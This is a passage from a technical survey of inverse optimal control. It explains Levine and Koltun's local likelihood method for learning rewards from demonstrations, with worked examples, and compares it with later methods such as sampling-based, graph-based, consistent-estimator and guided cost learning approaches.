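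The estimate of θ₂ is also nearly meaningless. With θ₁ held at 24.5, L is highest when θ₂ is about −570, which puts a very deep pit in the reward at 5, but L is only 0.02 lower with no pit at all. To use the learned reward near 5, a designer would need demonstrations from that region or a penalty that keeps weights near zero when the demonstrations barely constrain them.

If the expert provides two more demonstrations, at 4.9 and 5.1, maximising L gives weights of roughly 25 and 100. The expert was more precise near 5, so the learner infers a higher peak there. Maximising the exact likelihood instead gives about 41 for both weights, because under that model an expert who visits two peaks equally often must find them about equally rewarding.

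Which answer is better depends on why the expert went to each peak. If the starting position determined the peak, as it might for a driver who always joins the nearer road, how often the expert visited each peak is no evidence of which is higher, and the expert's precision is the better clue. A planner that searched the whole range with L's weights would then choose 5 every time and could do better than the expert. If the expert chose freely, the even split suggests that the peaks are equally high, and the learner that uses L is wrong. That learner's conclusion also depends on the peak width the designer chose, since an expert would be just as precise near a peak that was narrower but no higher.

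### An approximation or a different model of the expert

The two-peak task is a poor case for the Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian. Levine and Koltun take the technique from *Accurate Approximations for Posterior Moments and Marginal Densities* (Tierney and Kadane, 1986). Its main condition is that the distribution has a single peak. Users also normally expand around the maximum, where the gradient is zero, as lecture notes from the University of Toronto do. The 2012 method instead expands around the demonstration, which is only near a maximum, so L has a term in g.

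Murray and Onken (2020) note that the Gaussian is close to the true distribution where the Taylor series is accurate. This holds well enough here when there is a single peak. Maximising the exact likelihood with θ₂ = 0 gives θ₁ ≈ 26.0, so the approximate estimate of θ₁ is about 6 percent too low. With a far peak of 50, the quadratic leaves out nearly all of Z, so L is not a usable estimate of the exact likelihood.

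The better defence is that L describes a different expert. Levine and Koltun say the approximation amounts to assuming that the expert optimises locally when choosing actions and doesn't plan globally. They call this assumption strictly less restrictive than global optimality. That is correct when rewards are smooth and actions are unlimited, since every global optimum is then also a local one, but it isn't correct for a driver who has the accelerator pressed to the floor. More acceleration would earn more reward but is impossible, so the gradient at the best action is not zero, and the learner wrongly treats that action as suboptimal.

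Local optimisation can also cause problems after the reward has been learned. *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control* points out that a controller that optimises locally in a new situation has no way to choose which mode to start from, such as the north or south road. A good reward doesn't help if the controller starts in the wrong mode.

### From actions to states

A driver's actions affect most of the reward indirectly, by changing where the car goes. The learner therefore has to compute g and H by the chain rule. Write x for the list of states and J for the matrix that records how much each action shifts each later state. Then

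$$g=\frac{\partial r}{\partial u}+J\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x},\qquad H=\frac{\partial^2 r}{\partial u^2}+J\,\frac{\partial^2 r}{\partial x^2}\,J^{T}+\frac{\partial^2 x}{\partial u^2}\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}$$

In each formula, the first term is the direct effect of the actions on the reward, and the others are effects through the states.

For example, a cart starts at 0 on a track and makes two moves toward a target at 1. Each move u has an effort penalty of (a/2)u², and the final penalty is b/2 times the cart's squared distance from the target. The expert moves 0.4 each time and stops at 0.8. Making either move slightly longer increases the effort penalty by 0.4a per unit of added distance and reduces the final penalty by 0.2b. Both entries of the reward gradient are therefore 0.2b − 0.4a. They are zero when b = 2a, so we can infer from this one demonstration that the expert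 weights accuracy twice as heavily as effort. We can't infer the scale of the weights, because the demonstration is optimal for any positive weights in that ratio.

The Hessian shows how the two moves interact:

$$-H=\begin{pmatrix}a+b & b\\ b & a+b\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries are b because a longer first move makes a longer second move less useful. Without a penalty on effort (a = 0), all four entries would be b and the determinant would be zero. The expert could then lengthen one move and shorten the other without losing reward, so the reward would have no sharp peak. Penalizing the size of each action prevents this.

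The cart's position is the sum of its moves, so its dynamics are linear and the third term of H is zero. For nonlinear dynamics, Levine and Koltun drop that term from their fast algorithm because the term can link every action to every other in an irregular way. Dropping it amounts to linearising the dynamics around the demonstration.

The size of the resulting error depends on how strongly the expert still wants to change the state. For example, suppose an arm of length 1 has one joint at an angle of 0.5 radians, so the hand is at height sin 0.5 = 0.48. The reward falls with the squared distance between the hand and a target height, and it also penalizes effort, so the arm stops short of the target. If the target is at 0.6, dropping the term loses about 7 percent of the curvature from the distance part of the reward. If the target is at 2, far out of reach, it loses almost half. Levine and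 Koltun found that the version with the full Hessian gave similar results in their experiments.

### Cost in proportion to the length of the path

The slowest part of computing L is finding H⁻¹g. The Hessian has a row and a column for every action at every step, and a general solver takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so a path ten times as long takes 1,000 times as much work. Levine and Koltun consider this acceptable for paths of moderate length, since modern solvers handle symmetric matrices well, but they also give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the length of the path.

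The algorithm uses the fact that the reward at each step depends only on the state and action at that step, so the second derivatives of the reward form small separate blocks, one per step. It also uses the fact that an action can't change earlier states, so half of J is zero. The rest of J follows from two small matrices per step, A for the effect of the previous state on the present one and B for the effect of the present action. An action's effect on the state three steps later is the product of its B and the As of the next three steps. The paper's formula for J had the wrong indices, and Levine and Koltun published a correction on the project's web page.

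The learner therefore never needs to write out J. It computes the gradient in one pass from the last step to the first:

$$v_t=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_t}+A_{t+1}^{T}v_{t+1},\qquad g_t=\frac{\partial r}{\partial u_t}+B_t^{T}v_t$$

Here v_t measures how much the total reward from step t onward would change if the state at step t shifted slightly, and v is zero after the last step. For the cart, v is 0.2b at both steps, since a shift at either step moves the final position by the same amount. A similar pair of passes solves for H⁻¹g. The first expresses each step's solution in terms of the solution at the step before it, and the second computes the values. The same calculation also gives the determinant.

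Levine and Koltun also derive a version of the algorithm from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. Park and Levine, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, write it out as a backward recursion. It uses the same functions V and Q as the causal-entropy model, but both are now quadratic. With subscripts for derivatives, f for the dynamics and V′ for the value function at the next step, the curvatures are

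$$Q_{uu}=r_{uu}+f_u^{T}V'_{xx}f_u,\quad Q_{xx}=r_{xx}+f_x^{T}V'_{xx}f_x,\quad Q_{ux}=r_{ux}+f_u^{T}V'_{xx}f_x$$

$$V_{xx}=Q_{xx}-Q_{ux}^{T}Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_{ux}$$

and the slopes follow a similar pattern. Apart from a constant, each step then contributes $\tfrac12Q_u^{T}Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_u+\tfrac12\log|-Q_{uu}|$ to the log-likelihood. This has the same form as L, and the sum over all steps equals L when the dynamics are linear.

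For the cart with a = 1 and b = 2, −Q_uu is 3 at the second move and 5/3 at the first. Their product is 5, which is also the determinant of −H. −Q_uu is lower at the first move because the expert can still use the second move to correct an error. The model therefore allows more variation in the first move, where errors reduce the total reward less.

Earlier methods for linear-quadratic tasks learned the entries of a quadratic reward directly. Levine and Koltun object that when the task is not linear-quadratic, a quadratic fitted around one path gives little information about the reward in other states. Their method uses the quadratic only to compute L. The learner adjusts the weights of a general reward, which the designer can then apply in any state.

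The chain-rule formula for H also assumes that no part of the reward mixes states with actions. A reward that penalizes the power a motor uses breaks this assumption, because power is the product of torque, which is an action, and speed, which is part of the state. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which extends the method to several interacting agents, includes such mixed terms, and Park and Levine's recursion includes them through r_ux.

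### Linear rewards

In the simpler of the two variants, the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in most earlier work. The gradient and Hessian of the total reward are then weighted sums of the features' gradients and Hessians, with the same weights. The learner can compute the features' derivatives once for each demonstration and recombine them whenever the weights change. It never has to run a planner, whereas the 2004 algorithm runs one in every round.

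To improve the weights, the learner needs the slope of L with respect to each weight θ. Writing h for H⁻¹g,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=h^{T}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}-\tfrac12\,h^{T}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}h+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(H^{-1}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the demonstration at 0.8 with θ₁ = 24.5 and θ₂ = 0, the three terms are −0.041, 0.020 and 0.020. They cancel, which confirms that 24.5 is the best value. In larger problems a standard optimiser follows this slope uphill.

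With linear rewards, both g and H are linear in the weights. Both terms of L are concave functions of g and H as long as −H is positive definite, so any local maximum that the optimiser finds among weights that meet this condition is the highest one among them.

### Rewards from a Gaussian process

A weighted sum of features is too simple if the designer doesn't know the right features. For example, no single weight on following distance can express a preference for a moderate distance. The other variant therefore learns a nonlinear function of the features, representing the reward by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced this use of Gaussian processes.

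The learner picks a set of points in the space of feature values, usually those along the demonstrated paths, and learns a reward y for each. A kernel function measures how similar two points are. Leaving out a small noise term, it is

$$k(f,f')=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_k\lambda_k(f_k-f'_k)^2\Big)$$

The learner also fits β, which sets the overall scale, and one λ for each feature. A large λ means the reward changes quickly with that feature, and a λ of zero means the feature is irrelevant. The reward at a new point is kᵀK⁻¹y, where K holds the similarities among the chosen points and k holds their similarities to the new point.

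Suppose the only feature is following distance, measured in car lengths, and the learner has assigned a reward of 0 to a distance of 1 and a reward of 1 to a distance of 2. With β and λ both equal to 1, the formula gives a reward of 0.55 at a distance of 1.5, 0.83 at 3 and nearly 0 at 6. The reward changes smoothly between the two points and returns to zero far from them. The return to zero is an assumption built into the formula, since no driver has demonstrated a distance of six car lengths.

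With this many adjustable numbers, the learner could explain almost anything, so it adds a prior to L:

$$-\tfrac12\,y^{T}K^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log|K|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(K^{-2})-\sum_k\log(\lambda_k+1)$$

The first two terms are the log-probability of the rewards y under the Gaussian process, up to a constant. For a fixed kernel, they also stop the rewards from growing without limit when the demonstrations are perfect. The third term penalises kernels under which the reward at one chosen point almost determines the reward at another. The last term favours small λs, so the reward tends to depend on few features.

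Levine and Koltun describe the choice between the variants as the usual trade-off between bias and variance. The linear variant needs fewer demonstrations if the features suit the task, while the Gaussian process can work with cruder features. However, the Gaussian process lacks the guarantee against false peaks, because its reward is not linear in all the parameters the learner adjusts.

### Starting in a valley

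The learner can compute L only if −H is positive definite, but the initial weights may not meet this condition. For example, if θ₁ were −10 in the two-peak task, the demonstrations would lie in a valley, the second derivative at 0.8 would be +9.4, and L would contain the logarithm of a negative number.

Levine and Koltun therefore add a dummy feature with a gradient of zero and a Hessian of −I, where I is the identity matrix. No function has these derivatives everywhere, since a gradient that is zero everywhere implies a Hessian of zero. The feature is used only to add its weight θᵣ to every diagonal entry of −H. The learner doubles θᵣ until −H is positive definite for all the demonstrations. In this example, starting from 1, it would stop at 16, since 8 is less than the 9.4 needed.

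The dummy feature must be removed by the end of the optimisation. If the optimiser could set the feature's weight θᵣ freely, it would increase θᵣ without limit, because the feature makes the reward peak more sharply at every demonstration without adding any slope there. Removing the feature too quickly is also risky, because −H may become nearly singular and make the calculation unstable.

The augmented Lagrangian method removes the dummy feature gradually. The learner solves a series of maximisation problems with an added term −½μθᵣ² + λθᵣ, where λ is a multiplier, not a kernel parameter. After each problem, it lowers λ by μθᵣ and multiplies μ by ten if θᵣ has not shrunk. In the two-peak task with θ₂ = 0, starting from μ = 1 and λ = 0, the first problem gives θ₁ = 24.4 and θᵣ = 0.09. λ then drops to −0.09, which almost exactly offsets the benefit of keeping the dummy feature, and θᵣ falls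 to 0.0003 in the second problem. A plain penalty would need a very large μ to push θᵣ that low.

### Conditions for using the method

The derivation assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, so that a starting state and a list of actions fix the whole path. If a gust of wind can move the car, the driver will react to it, so no list of actions chosen in advance describes the driver's behaviour. The exponential formula for P also fails in that case, as Gammelli and colleagues note and the example of the risky shortcut showed. The learner must also know the dynamics, or at least be able to measure how small changes in the actions affect the states.

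The number of steps must be fixed, because a driver who decides when to stop is choosing the length of u, and adding or removing a step is not a small change that a gradient can measure. L is also unaffected by any constant in the reward, because constants have no slope, yet such a constant can determine whether a driver who is free to stop keeps going. The learned reward therefore can't be used to decide when a task should end.

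Finally, the features must be differentiable with respect to states and actions. The learner can estimate the derivatives numerically if there is no formula for them, but it cannot use discontinuous features. Abbeel and Ng's 0-or-1 lane features have zero slope and curvature inside a lane, so L would contain no information about their weights. A designer would have to replace them with smooth features, such as the squared distance from the centre of the lane.

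## How well the local method works, and what was built on it

A reward learned only from the area around each demonstration could be wrong elsewhere, so Levine and Koltun tested their learned rewards by using them to plan over the whole task, from starting points outside the demonstrations.

### Reward loss on the best possible paths

For each learned reward, they drew 32 random starting states and computed two paths from each, one globally optimal under the true reward and the other under the learned reward. They scored both paths with the true reward and called the difference the reward loss. In the lake example, where each minute lowers the reward by one unit, the loss is 5 if the planner takes the south road under the learned reward. A learned reward that explains a well-driven bad route therefore still has a loss if the planner chooses that route under it.

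The simplest task was to cross a plane in continuous steps. The true reward had a peak in the centre and four pits around it, and it penalised the square of each step's length. The learners' features were 25 smooth bumps on an even grid, plus the squared step length. They learned from 4 to 64 demonstrations, and each test ran eight times. Levine and Koltun produced the globally optimal demonstrations by searching a discretised version of the task, and the locally optimal ones by starting from random actions and improving them with small changes until no small change helped.

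Levine and Koltun compared their method with the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, with states and actions restricted to a grid, and with OptV, a 2010 method by Dvijotham and Todorov. OptV learns the value function directly and so avoids repeated planning, but it needed discretised actions. It also can't learn a reward that depends on actions, so Levine and Koltun gave it the true weight of the step penalty.

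Both variants of the local method converged to the correct policy with either kind of demonstration. The linear variant needed fewer demonstrations because the bumps suited the true reward. The maximum-entropy learner did not converge when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, however many it had. OptV had trouble with parts of the plane that the demonstrations did not cover.

The comparison between the local method and maximum entropy does not isolate the effect of poor demonstrations, because the grid adds errors even when the demonstrations are perfect. Comparing the maximum-entropy learner's results across the two tests is fairer, because the grid was the same and only the demonstrations changed. Its failure to converge in the second test is therefore good evidence that assuming global optimality causes errors when the demonstrations are only locally optimal. But the test also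 suited the local method, because a program produced the poor demonstrations by exactly the kind of local search that the method assumes, whereas people may fall short in other ways.

### Robot arms with up to eight links

In the other simulated task, a robot arm with a motor at each joint moved in a plane, and the reward depended on the position of its hand.

On the two-link arm, Levine and Koltun tried replacing the 25 bumps with the two coordinates of the hand. Only the Gaussian-process variant could then learn the reward. The other learners could not have represented that reward, whichever likelihood they used, because no weighted sum of two coordinates has a peak surrounded by pits. The result is therefore little evidence about local methods. A fairer comparison would have been with the 2011 method by Levine, Popović and Koltun, which combined a Gaussian process with the ordinary maximum-entropy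 likelihood.

They then lengthened the arm from two links to eight. The local method's running time grew moderately and its rewards did not become noticeably worse. OptV's running time grew exponentially, and the maximum-entropy method was already impractical with three links. This is a fair comparison of what a researcher could run in 2012, and a strong result for the local method. It doesn't show that the local likelihood is more accurate than the exact likelihood, because nobody could compute the latter for these arms.

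The reward loss is also harder to trust for arms with many links. Levine and Koltun looked for globally optimal test paths by solving a discretised task and refining the result. A full grid for an eight-link arm would be far too large, so the search must have used a coarser description of the arm and may have missed better paths.

### Three styles of driving

To test the method on human demonstrations, Levine and Koltun built a driving simulator in which a person controls the accelerator, brakes and steering. In the 2004 simulator, the driver could only choose among five positions on the road. The Gaussian-process variant learned from sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver who cuts off other cars, an evasive driver who goes fast but keeps clear of them, and a tailgater. It used speed, distance from the lane centres, and features that peaked smoothly in front of, behind and beside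 each of the other cars.

The table compares the learned drivers with human drives that began from the same states and were not used in training. "Close" means within two car lengths. The times are evidently totals over several drives, since one example lasts only 13 seconds.

| Style | Driver | Average speed | Close behind another car | Close in front of another car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
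| | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

Levine and Koltun say the statistics of the learned paths "closely resemble" the human ones. The speeds of the first two drivers do. But the learned evasive driver is close to other cars for 10.9 seconds, compared with 7.3 for the human, although that style is meant to keep clear of them. The learned tailgater is the weakest match, since it drives 15 percent more slowly than the human and never gets in front of another car.

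One possible explanation is that the human sometimes overtook a slow car to follow a faster one. The learned reward is high just behind any car, so a planner that searches for small improvements tends to stay behind the first car it reaches. The state space is too large for an exhaustive search, so the planner may be at fault rather than the reward.

Plots of the learned rewards look sensible. The aggressive driver's reward is high in front of other cars, the evasive driver's is low all around them, and the tailgater's is high behind them. Testing on unseen drives was an improvement on the 2004 experiment, which compared each learned policy with the demonstration it had learned from. But the statistics in the table again measure almost the same things as the features. The test also included no other method for comparison, not even a cloned policy, which needs no discretisation and could have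 run on the same data.

### The price of ignoring other routes

The local method can learn from demonstrations that follow a poor overall plan but, as in the two-peak task, it does not use the information in a well-informed expert's choice of one plan over the others. Suppose a driver has tried both roads around the lake and takes the south road nine days out of ten. If both roads allow the same variation in steering and braking, the exact maximum-entropy model implies that the south road's reward is log 9 ≈ 2.2 higher for this driver. The local method learns about steering and braking from all ten drives but does not use the nine-to-one split.

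The 2012 experiments show the benefit of this trade but don't measure its disadvantage. If the demonstrations were globally optimal, a learner that used global information should have needed fewer of them, but the only such learner tested was restricted to a grid. A finer grid might have revealed the disadvantage for two-link arms and movements on a plane. For an eight-link arm there was no practical alternative, so a designer had good reason to accept the trade however large the disadvantage was.

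### Arms that must choose a way around obstacles

A robot reaching across a cluttered table can pass to the left or right of a bottle, or over it. In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues argue that a quadratic approximation around one path is poorly suited to such tasks because obstacles divide the good paths into separate groups.

Their main concern is where a local controller should start in a new situation, a problem mentioned in the previous section. A controller that starts from the wrong path may produce a smooth movement that people find unacceptable, such as carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The 2012 tests on simulated tasks avoided this by planning globally with the learned reward. No planner can guarantee a globally optimal path for a real seven-jointed arm, so the objection applies where the local method is most needed.

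Byravan and colleagues believe that planned movements usually look wrong because of coarse choices, such as the side from which the arm approaches an object, and that existing planners already handle smoothness well. Their method learns the coarse choices from a graph:

1. Sample arm positions around the straight line from start to goal, in the space of joint angles, spreading them more widely near the middle.
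2. Connect each position to its nearest neighbours.
3. Find the path through the graph closest to each demonstration.
4. Learn the reward weights with the maximum-entropy method, which can sum over paths in a graph.

In a new situation, the program builds a new graph and finds a path through it with a good overall shape. It then smooths that path by local optimisation under the learned reward.

They applied the method to approaching an object from a given side, carrying a can upright, and carrying a cup upright without passing over electronics. Four people guided the arms by hand to give about 50 demonstrations per task. The learner used about 100 yes-or-no features. These have no slope, so they would be useless in Levine and Koltun's likelihood. But the graph represents only paths near the straight line, and it may contain no position in which the cup is exactly upright. Using the graph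 therefore restores the comparison between routes but loses fine detail, which the method relies on the final smoothing to recover.

### Sampling instead of a quadratic

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, keep the exact maximum-entropy model and estimate its gradient from samples. They call the accuracy of the Laplace approximation questionable for complex costs. Their program starts from a list of actions u and repeatedly applies the update

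$$u_{\text{new}}=u+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\nabla r(u)+\delta z$$

where δ is a small step size and z is fresh random noise. The gradient moves the actions towards higher reward, and the noise keeps them from settling at the top. With small steps and enough repetitions, the program visits lists of actions in proportion to exp(r(u)). This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. The samples' average features then stand in for the model's feature expectations.

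No step requires a Hessian, so the reward can be a neural network. The method learns only the reward, whereas guided cost learning, a method from 2016, also trains a policy to supply the samples. Xu and colleagues also tried their method without noise. This turns the sampler into an ordinary planner, and the learner then matches the expert's average features but no longer models how much the expert's behaviour varies. They applied both versions to driving, with one controlled vehicle and with several, and report that the learned costs were suitable for control.

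Sampling can still be local in practice. In the two-peak task, the reward is 24.5 at both peaks and 6.6 halfway between them, so the model makes actions at the midpoint about 58 million times less likely than actions at a peak. A sampler that starts near one peak will almost never reach the other, so its estimate covers the same neighbourhood as the quadratic, though it describes the shape more accurately. Xu and colleagues train a second program to propose starting points, partly because a good start helps the sampler find the best peaks. Their method therefore takes other routes into account only if that program proposes them.

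Receding-horizon matching compares the learner with the expert over only a few seconds at a time. The learner starts from a state in the demonstration, plans the next few seconds under its current reward, compares the plan with what the expert did, and then moves on to a later state. Within each window, it can compare quite different manoeuvres, such as passing a parked car on either side. But it can misinterpret actions whose benefit comes later. For example, a driver who slows down for an exit half a minute away seems, in a five-second window, to like driving slowly.

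### Drivers who react to each other

An automated car needs to predict what the people around it will do, and a learned reward is one way to do so. From 2016 onwards, Sadigh and colleagues built reward-based models of human drivers so that a car could plan around them. *Diversity in Action* describes the 2018 version of this work, which used Levine and Koltun's method to infer drivers' rewards from real-world data. To simplify the inference, the 2018 version treated the other cars as moving obstacles whose recorded paths would have stayed the same whatever the driver did. For planning, it assumed that the cars take turns and announce each action before carrying it out.

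The obstacle assumption does little harm if two people act only once and at the same moment, because neither has time to react. Over several steps, it can distort the inferred reward. For example, a driver may edge forward at a crossing so that a pedestrian waits. If the learner assumes that the pedestrian would have waited anyway, it has to attribute the edging forward to something else, perhaps a liking for being near the crossing. Other researchers had instead assumed that a single controller chooses everyone's actions to maximise a shared reward, which makes the waiting pedestrian seem more considerate than they may be.

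*Diversity in Action* extends the local method to two agents who have separate rewards and cannot announce their actions. Its algorithm works backwards along the recorded paths. At each step, it approximates both rewards by quadratics and, when solving for one agent, treats the other as an unpredictable part of the environment. Each agent's policy is then a Gaussian whose mean depends on the other's mean, and the algorithm finds both means by solving a pair of linear equations. It then updates each agent's value function and moves to the previous step. Because every calculation has a formula, the learner can compute how the predicted actions change with the reward weights without running a reinforcement-learning program for each new set of weights.

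In simulations, dropping the assumption of instant communication significantly changed both the inferred rewards and the predicted actions. According to the paper, the new predictions are closer to what would be expected in real traffic. These changes are a good reason to doubt rewards inferred under the simpler assumptions, but simulations can't show which model better predicts real pedestrians. The method also shares the main weakness of the quadratic approximation, since it accounts only for small changes to how each person moved. If a pedestrian could have crossed either before or after the car, the method leaves out the option they didn't take.

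### Rewards that make the slope zero

Control engineers often use a simpler local test, which requires only that the slope be zero. Pontryagin's principle, a standard result in control theory, expresses this condition at each moment using the costate, which is the v of the previous section with costs in place of rewards. The learner looks for the weights that bring the slope closest to zero. With linear features, the squared slope is cᵀWc, where c is the list of weights and the matrix W comes from the recorded path, and the learner minimises it with one weight fixed at 1.

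The slope method requires only a small quadratic program, but it uses less information than Levine and Koltun's likelihood. Suppose the cart from the previous section, with effort weight a and accuracy weight b, makes moves of 0.5 and 0.3 instead of two moves of 0.4. No positive weights make both slopes zero. With a fixed at 1, the slope method gives b = 2, and the unevenness of the moves does not affect the result. Maximizing the likelihood gives a ≈ 99 and b ≈ 210. The size of the expert's error determines the scale of these weights, and their ratio is slightly different, 2.13, because the likelihood also depends on curvature. The slope is also zero at the bottom of a valley, which the likelihood rules out but the slope method alone does not.

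*Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (Islam, 2026) applied the slope method to GPS recordings of ten birds, taken every 0.2 seconds. Islam assumed that each follower tries to copy the path of a bird ahead of it after a delay of 0.2 or 0.6 seconds. The nine terms of the follower's cost function are squared position error, squared velocity error and squared acceleration, each in three directions. Islam fixed the weight on vertical acceleration at 1.

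For a bird called M, the data from four flights together gave weights of 0 on position, about 4 to 5 on velocity and about 39 on horizontal acceleration. Islam suggests that the pigeons may care more about saving energy and matching velocity than about following an exact path. This is plausible, but the weights are weak evidence for it, because for another bird, B, the weights on horizontal acceleration were about 5 on one flight and about 300 on another.

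Islam acknowledges that the analysis did not find a unique solution. The condition number, which compares how tightly the data constrain the best- and worst-determined combinations of weights, ranged from about 10¹¹ to 7 × 10¹⁴. At values this high, very different weights fit the data almost equally well. Combining the four flights did not help because they were too similar, and Islam recommends recording more varied flights.

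Some problems with the interpretation would remain even with better data. The weights on velocity and acceleration have different units, so measuring time in minutes instead of seconds would change their ratio by a factor of 3,600. The zero weight on position is also ambiguous. The cost treats any distance from the leader's delayed path as an error, so a pigeon that carefully stays two metres to the leader's left would appear indifferent to position.

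### Estimators with a guarantee

Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, object that slope methods recover only a cost for which the observed path is locally optimal, so a controller built from this cost may perform badly. The objection also applies to Levine and Koltun's method, though Wang, Zhang and Ringh do not direct it at them. In the two-peak task, demonstrations near one peak barely constrained the height of the other, so a controller that planned globally with the learned reward could go to the wrong peak.

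Their alternative checks every possible action. Let C be the cost of a step and V(s) the lowest total cost that one can expect from state s onward. The excess cost of an action is

$$\psi(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s)$$

The excess of an action a is the extra cost of taking it once and behaving optimally afterwards. It is zero for an optimal action and never negative. On the two-lane road, suppose each step in the left lane costs 1 and each step in the right lane costs 0. Then V is 0 in the right lane and 1.22 in the left. The expert's actions have an excess of 0, while leaving the right lane or staying in the left one has an excess of 0.88.

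The learner searches for C and V together. It requires ψ to be at least zero for every state and action, including those not demonstrated, and makes ψ as small as possible on the demonstrations. A constant cost would make ψ zero everywhere, so the learner also requires the total of ψ over all states and actions to be at least 1. To make the search practical, Wang and colleagues approximate the unknown functions by polynomials and replace the requirement that ψ is never negative with a sum-of-squares condition. The problem is then convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. They prove that the estimator is consistent, meaning that the expert's excess cost under the learned cost approaches zero as the number of demonstrations and the degree of the polynomials grow. If the weights that fit are unique up to scale, the learned weights approach the true ones.

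On a simulated inverted pendulum, about 100 samples reduced the error in the weights to around 5 percent with low-degree polynomials and around 2 percent with higher-degree ones. More data did not help after that, because the polynomials limited the accuracy. In another test, the demonstrations came from pendulums whose dynamics differed by 5 percent from the learner's model. The controller based on the learned cost started from an angle outside the demonstrations' range of starting angles, and it performed better than a cloned policy trained on the same data. This supports the claim that a cost can transfer better than copied actions, although the comparison covers only one starting state.

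Errors in the recordings also cause a problem. If a cart stands exactly on its target but the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the recorded squared distance still averages 0.0025, so the expert seems to tolerate being slightly off target. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, correct for this by estimating what such averages would have been without the noise. The learner must know the distribution of the sensor errors and the system's dynamics. In simulations of a heating system, with the weight vector scaled to length 1, the average error in the weights fell to about 0.02 with 512 demonstrations at all three noise levels tested.

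Both estimators assume that the expert is globally optimal, an assumption Levine and Koltun set out to avoid. The driver who takes the slow road around the lake turns south, which has an excess cost of about five minutes under the true cost function. Such an estimator would search for a different cost function under which the south road is best, and its guarantee would not apply.

The tests also used only systems with one or two state dimensions, and the 2025 paper leaves larger systems to future work. A general polynomial of degree ten in the pendulum's three variables (angle, speed and control) has 286 coefficients. One for the eight-link arm, which has 16 state dimensions and eight motors, would have about 131 million.

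## Learning rewards without solving the planning problem each time

The 2004 algorithm is hard to apply to an eight-link arm because it solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem in every round. If one such run takes a day, the 30 rounds of the driving experiments would take a month, most of it spent optimizing policies for rewards that the learner soon replaces. Ho and colleagues add that results can get much worse if the planner stops short of the optimum. The basic version also requires known dynamics, and nobody has an exact model of how a gripper, a wet plate and a dish rack interact.

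*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) calls this design counter-intuitive because imitation should be easier than reinforcement learning, yet the algorithm repeatedly solves a reinforcement learning problem in order to imitate.

### Training the policy and the reward together

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) kept the maximum-entropy model but changed the learning procedure. The learner improves one policy a little at a time and updates the reward between improvements, instead of finding the best policy for each reward.

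The policy's runs also serve to estimate the partition function Z, which Levine and Koltun had approximated with a Gaussian around each demonstration. If q(τ) is the probability that the current policy produces trajectory τ, then Z is the average of exp(r(τ))/q(τ) over M sampled runs. This technique is called importance sampling. With N demonstrations, the learner maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_\theta(\tau_i)-\log\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp r_\theta(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}$$

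and the gradient is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\nabla r_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac{\sum_j w_j\nabla r_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp r_\theta(\tau_j)}{q(\tau_j)}$$

For a linear reward, this is again the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. The weights w correct for the policy taking some actions more often than the model would. Suppose the current reward is zero for both action A and action B, but the policy takes A 70 percent of the time. In ten samples with seven As and three Bs, each A has a weight of 1/0.7 = 1.43 and each B has a weight of 1/0.3 = 3.33. The weights for each action add up to 10, so the estimate treats the two actions as equally likely, as they are under the model when their rewards are equal.

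Importance sampling works badly if q rarely produces good trajectories. In the two-peak task, the expert's actions varied by about 0.2 around a peak, within a range of 20. Only 2 percent of uniformly random actions fall that close to the peak. If a task needs ten such actions in a row, the share is about 10⁻¹⁷. Finn and colleagues therefore train the policy on the current reward, which moves the samples towards trajectories that the reward rates highly. Each round works as follows:

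1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the runs to all earlier samples.
2. Update the reward with the gradient above.
3. Fit a simple linear model of the dynamics to the latest runs, with separate coefficients for each time step.
4. Use that model to improve the policy under the new reward, with a limit on how far the policy may change.

The method needs no model of the dynamics in advance, and the reward can be a neural network that takes the robot's raw state as input. Finn and colleagues tested it in simulation and on two real manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. In one, a PR2 robot learned to place a dish gently in a plate rack. They report that the method learned much harder tasks than earlier methods could, with far fewer samples, and say that adapting the samples was crucial on the robots.

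These results were impressive for 2016, but they are stronger evidence about the policies than about the rewards. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that a few demonstrations may not determine a good reward everywhere in a complex task, and they suggest keeping the trained policy in that case. The estimate of Z also leaves out any good trajectory that the policy never finds, as happens when a sampler gets stuck near one peak.

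### Small policy steps towards the expert

Ho and colleagues applied the same economy to apprenticeship learning. They minimise the worst-case shortfall that the 2004 and 2007 methods have in common,

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\big[V_r(\pi_E)-V_r(\pi)\big]$$

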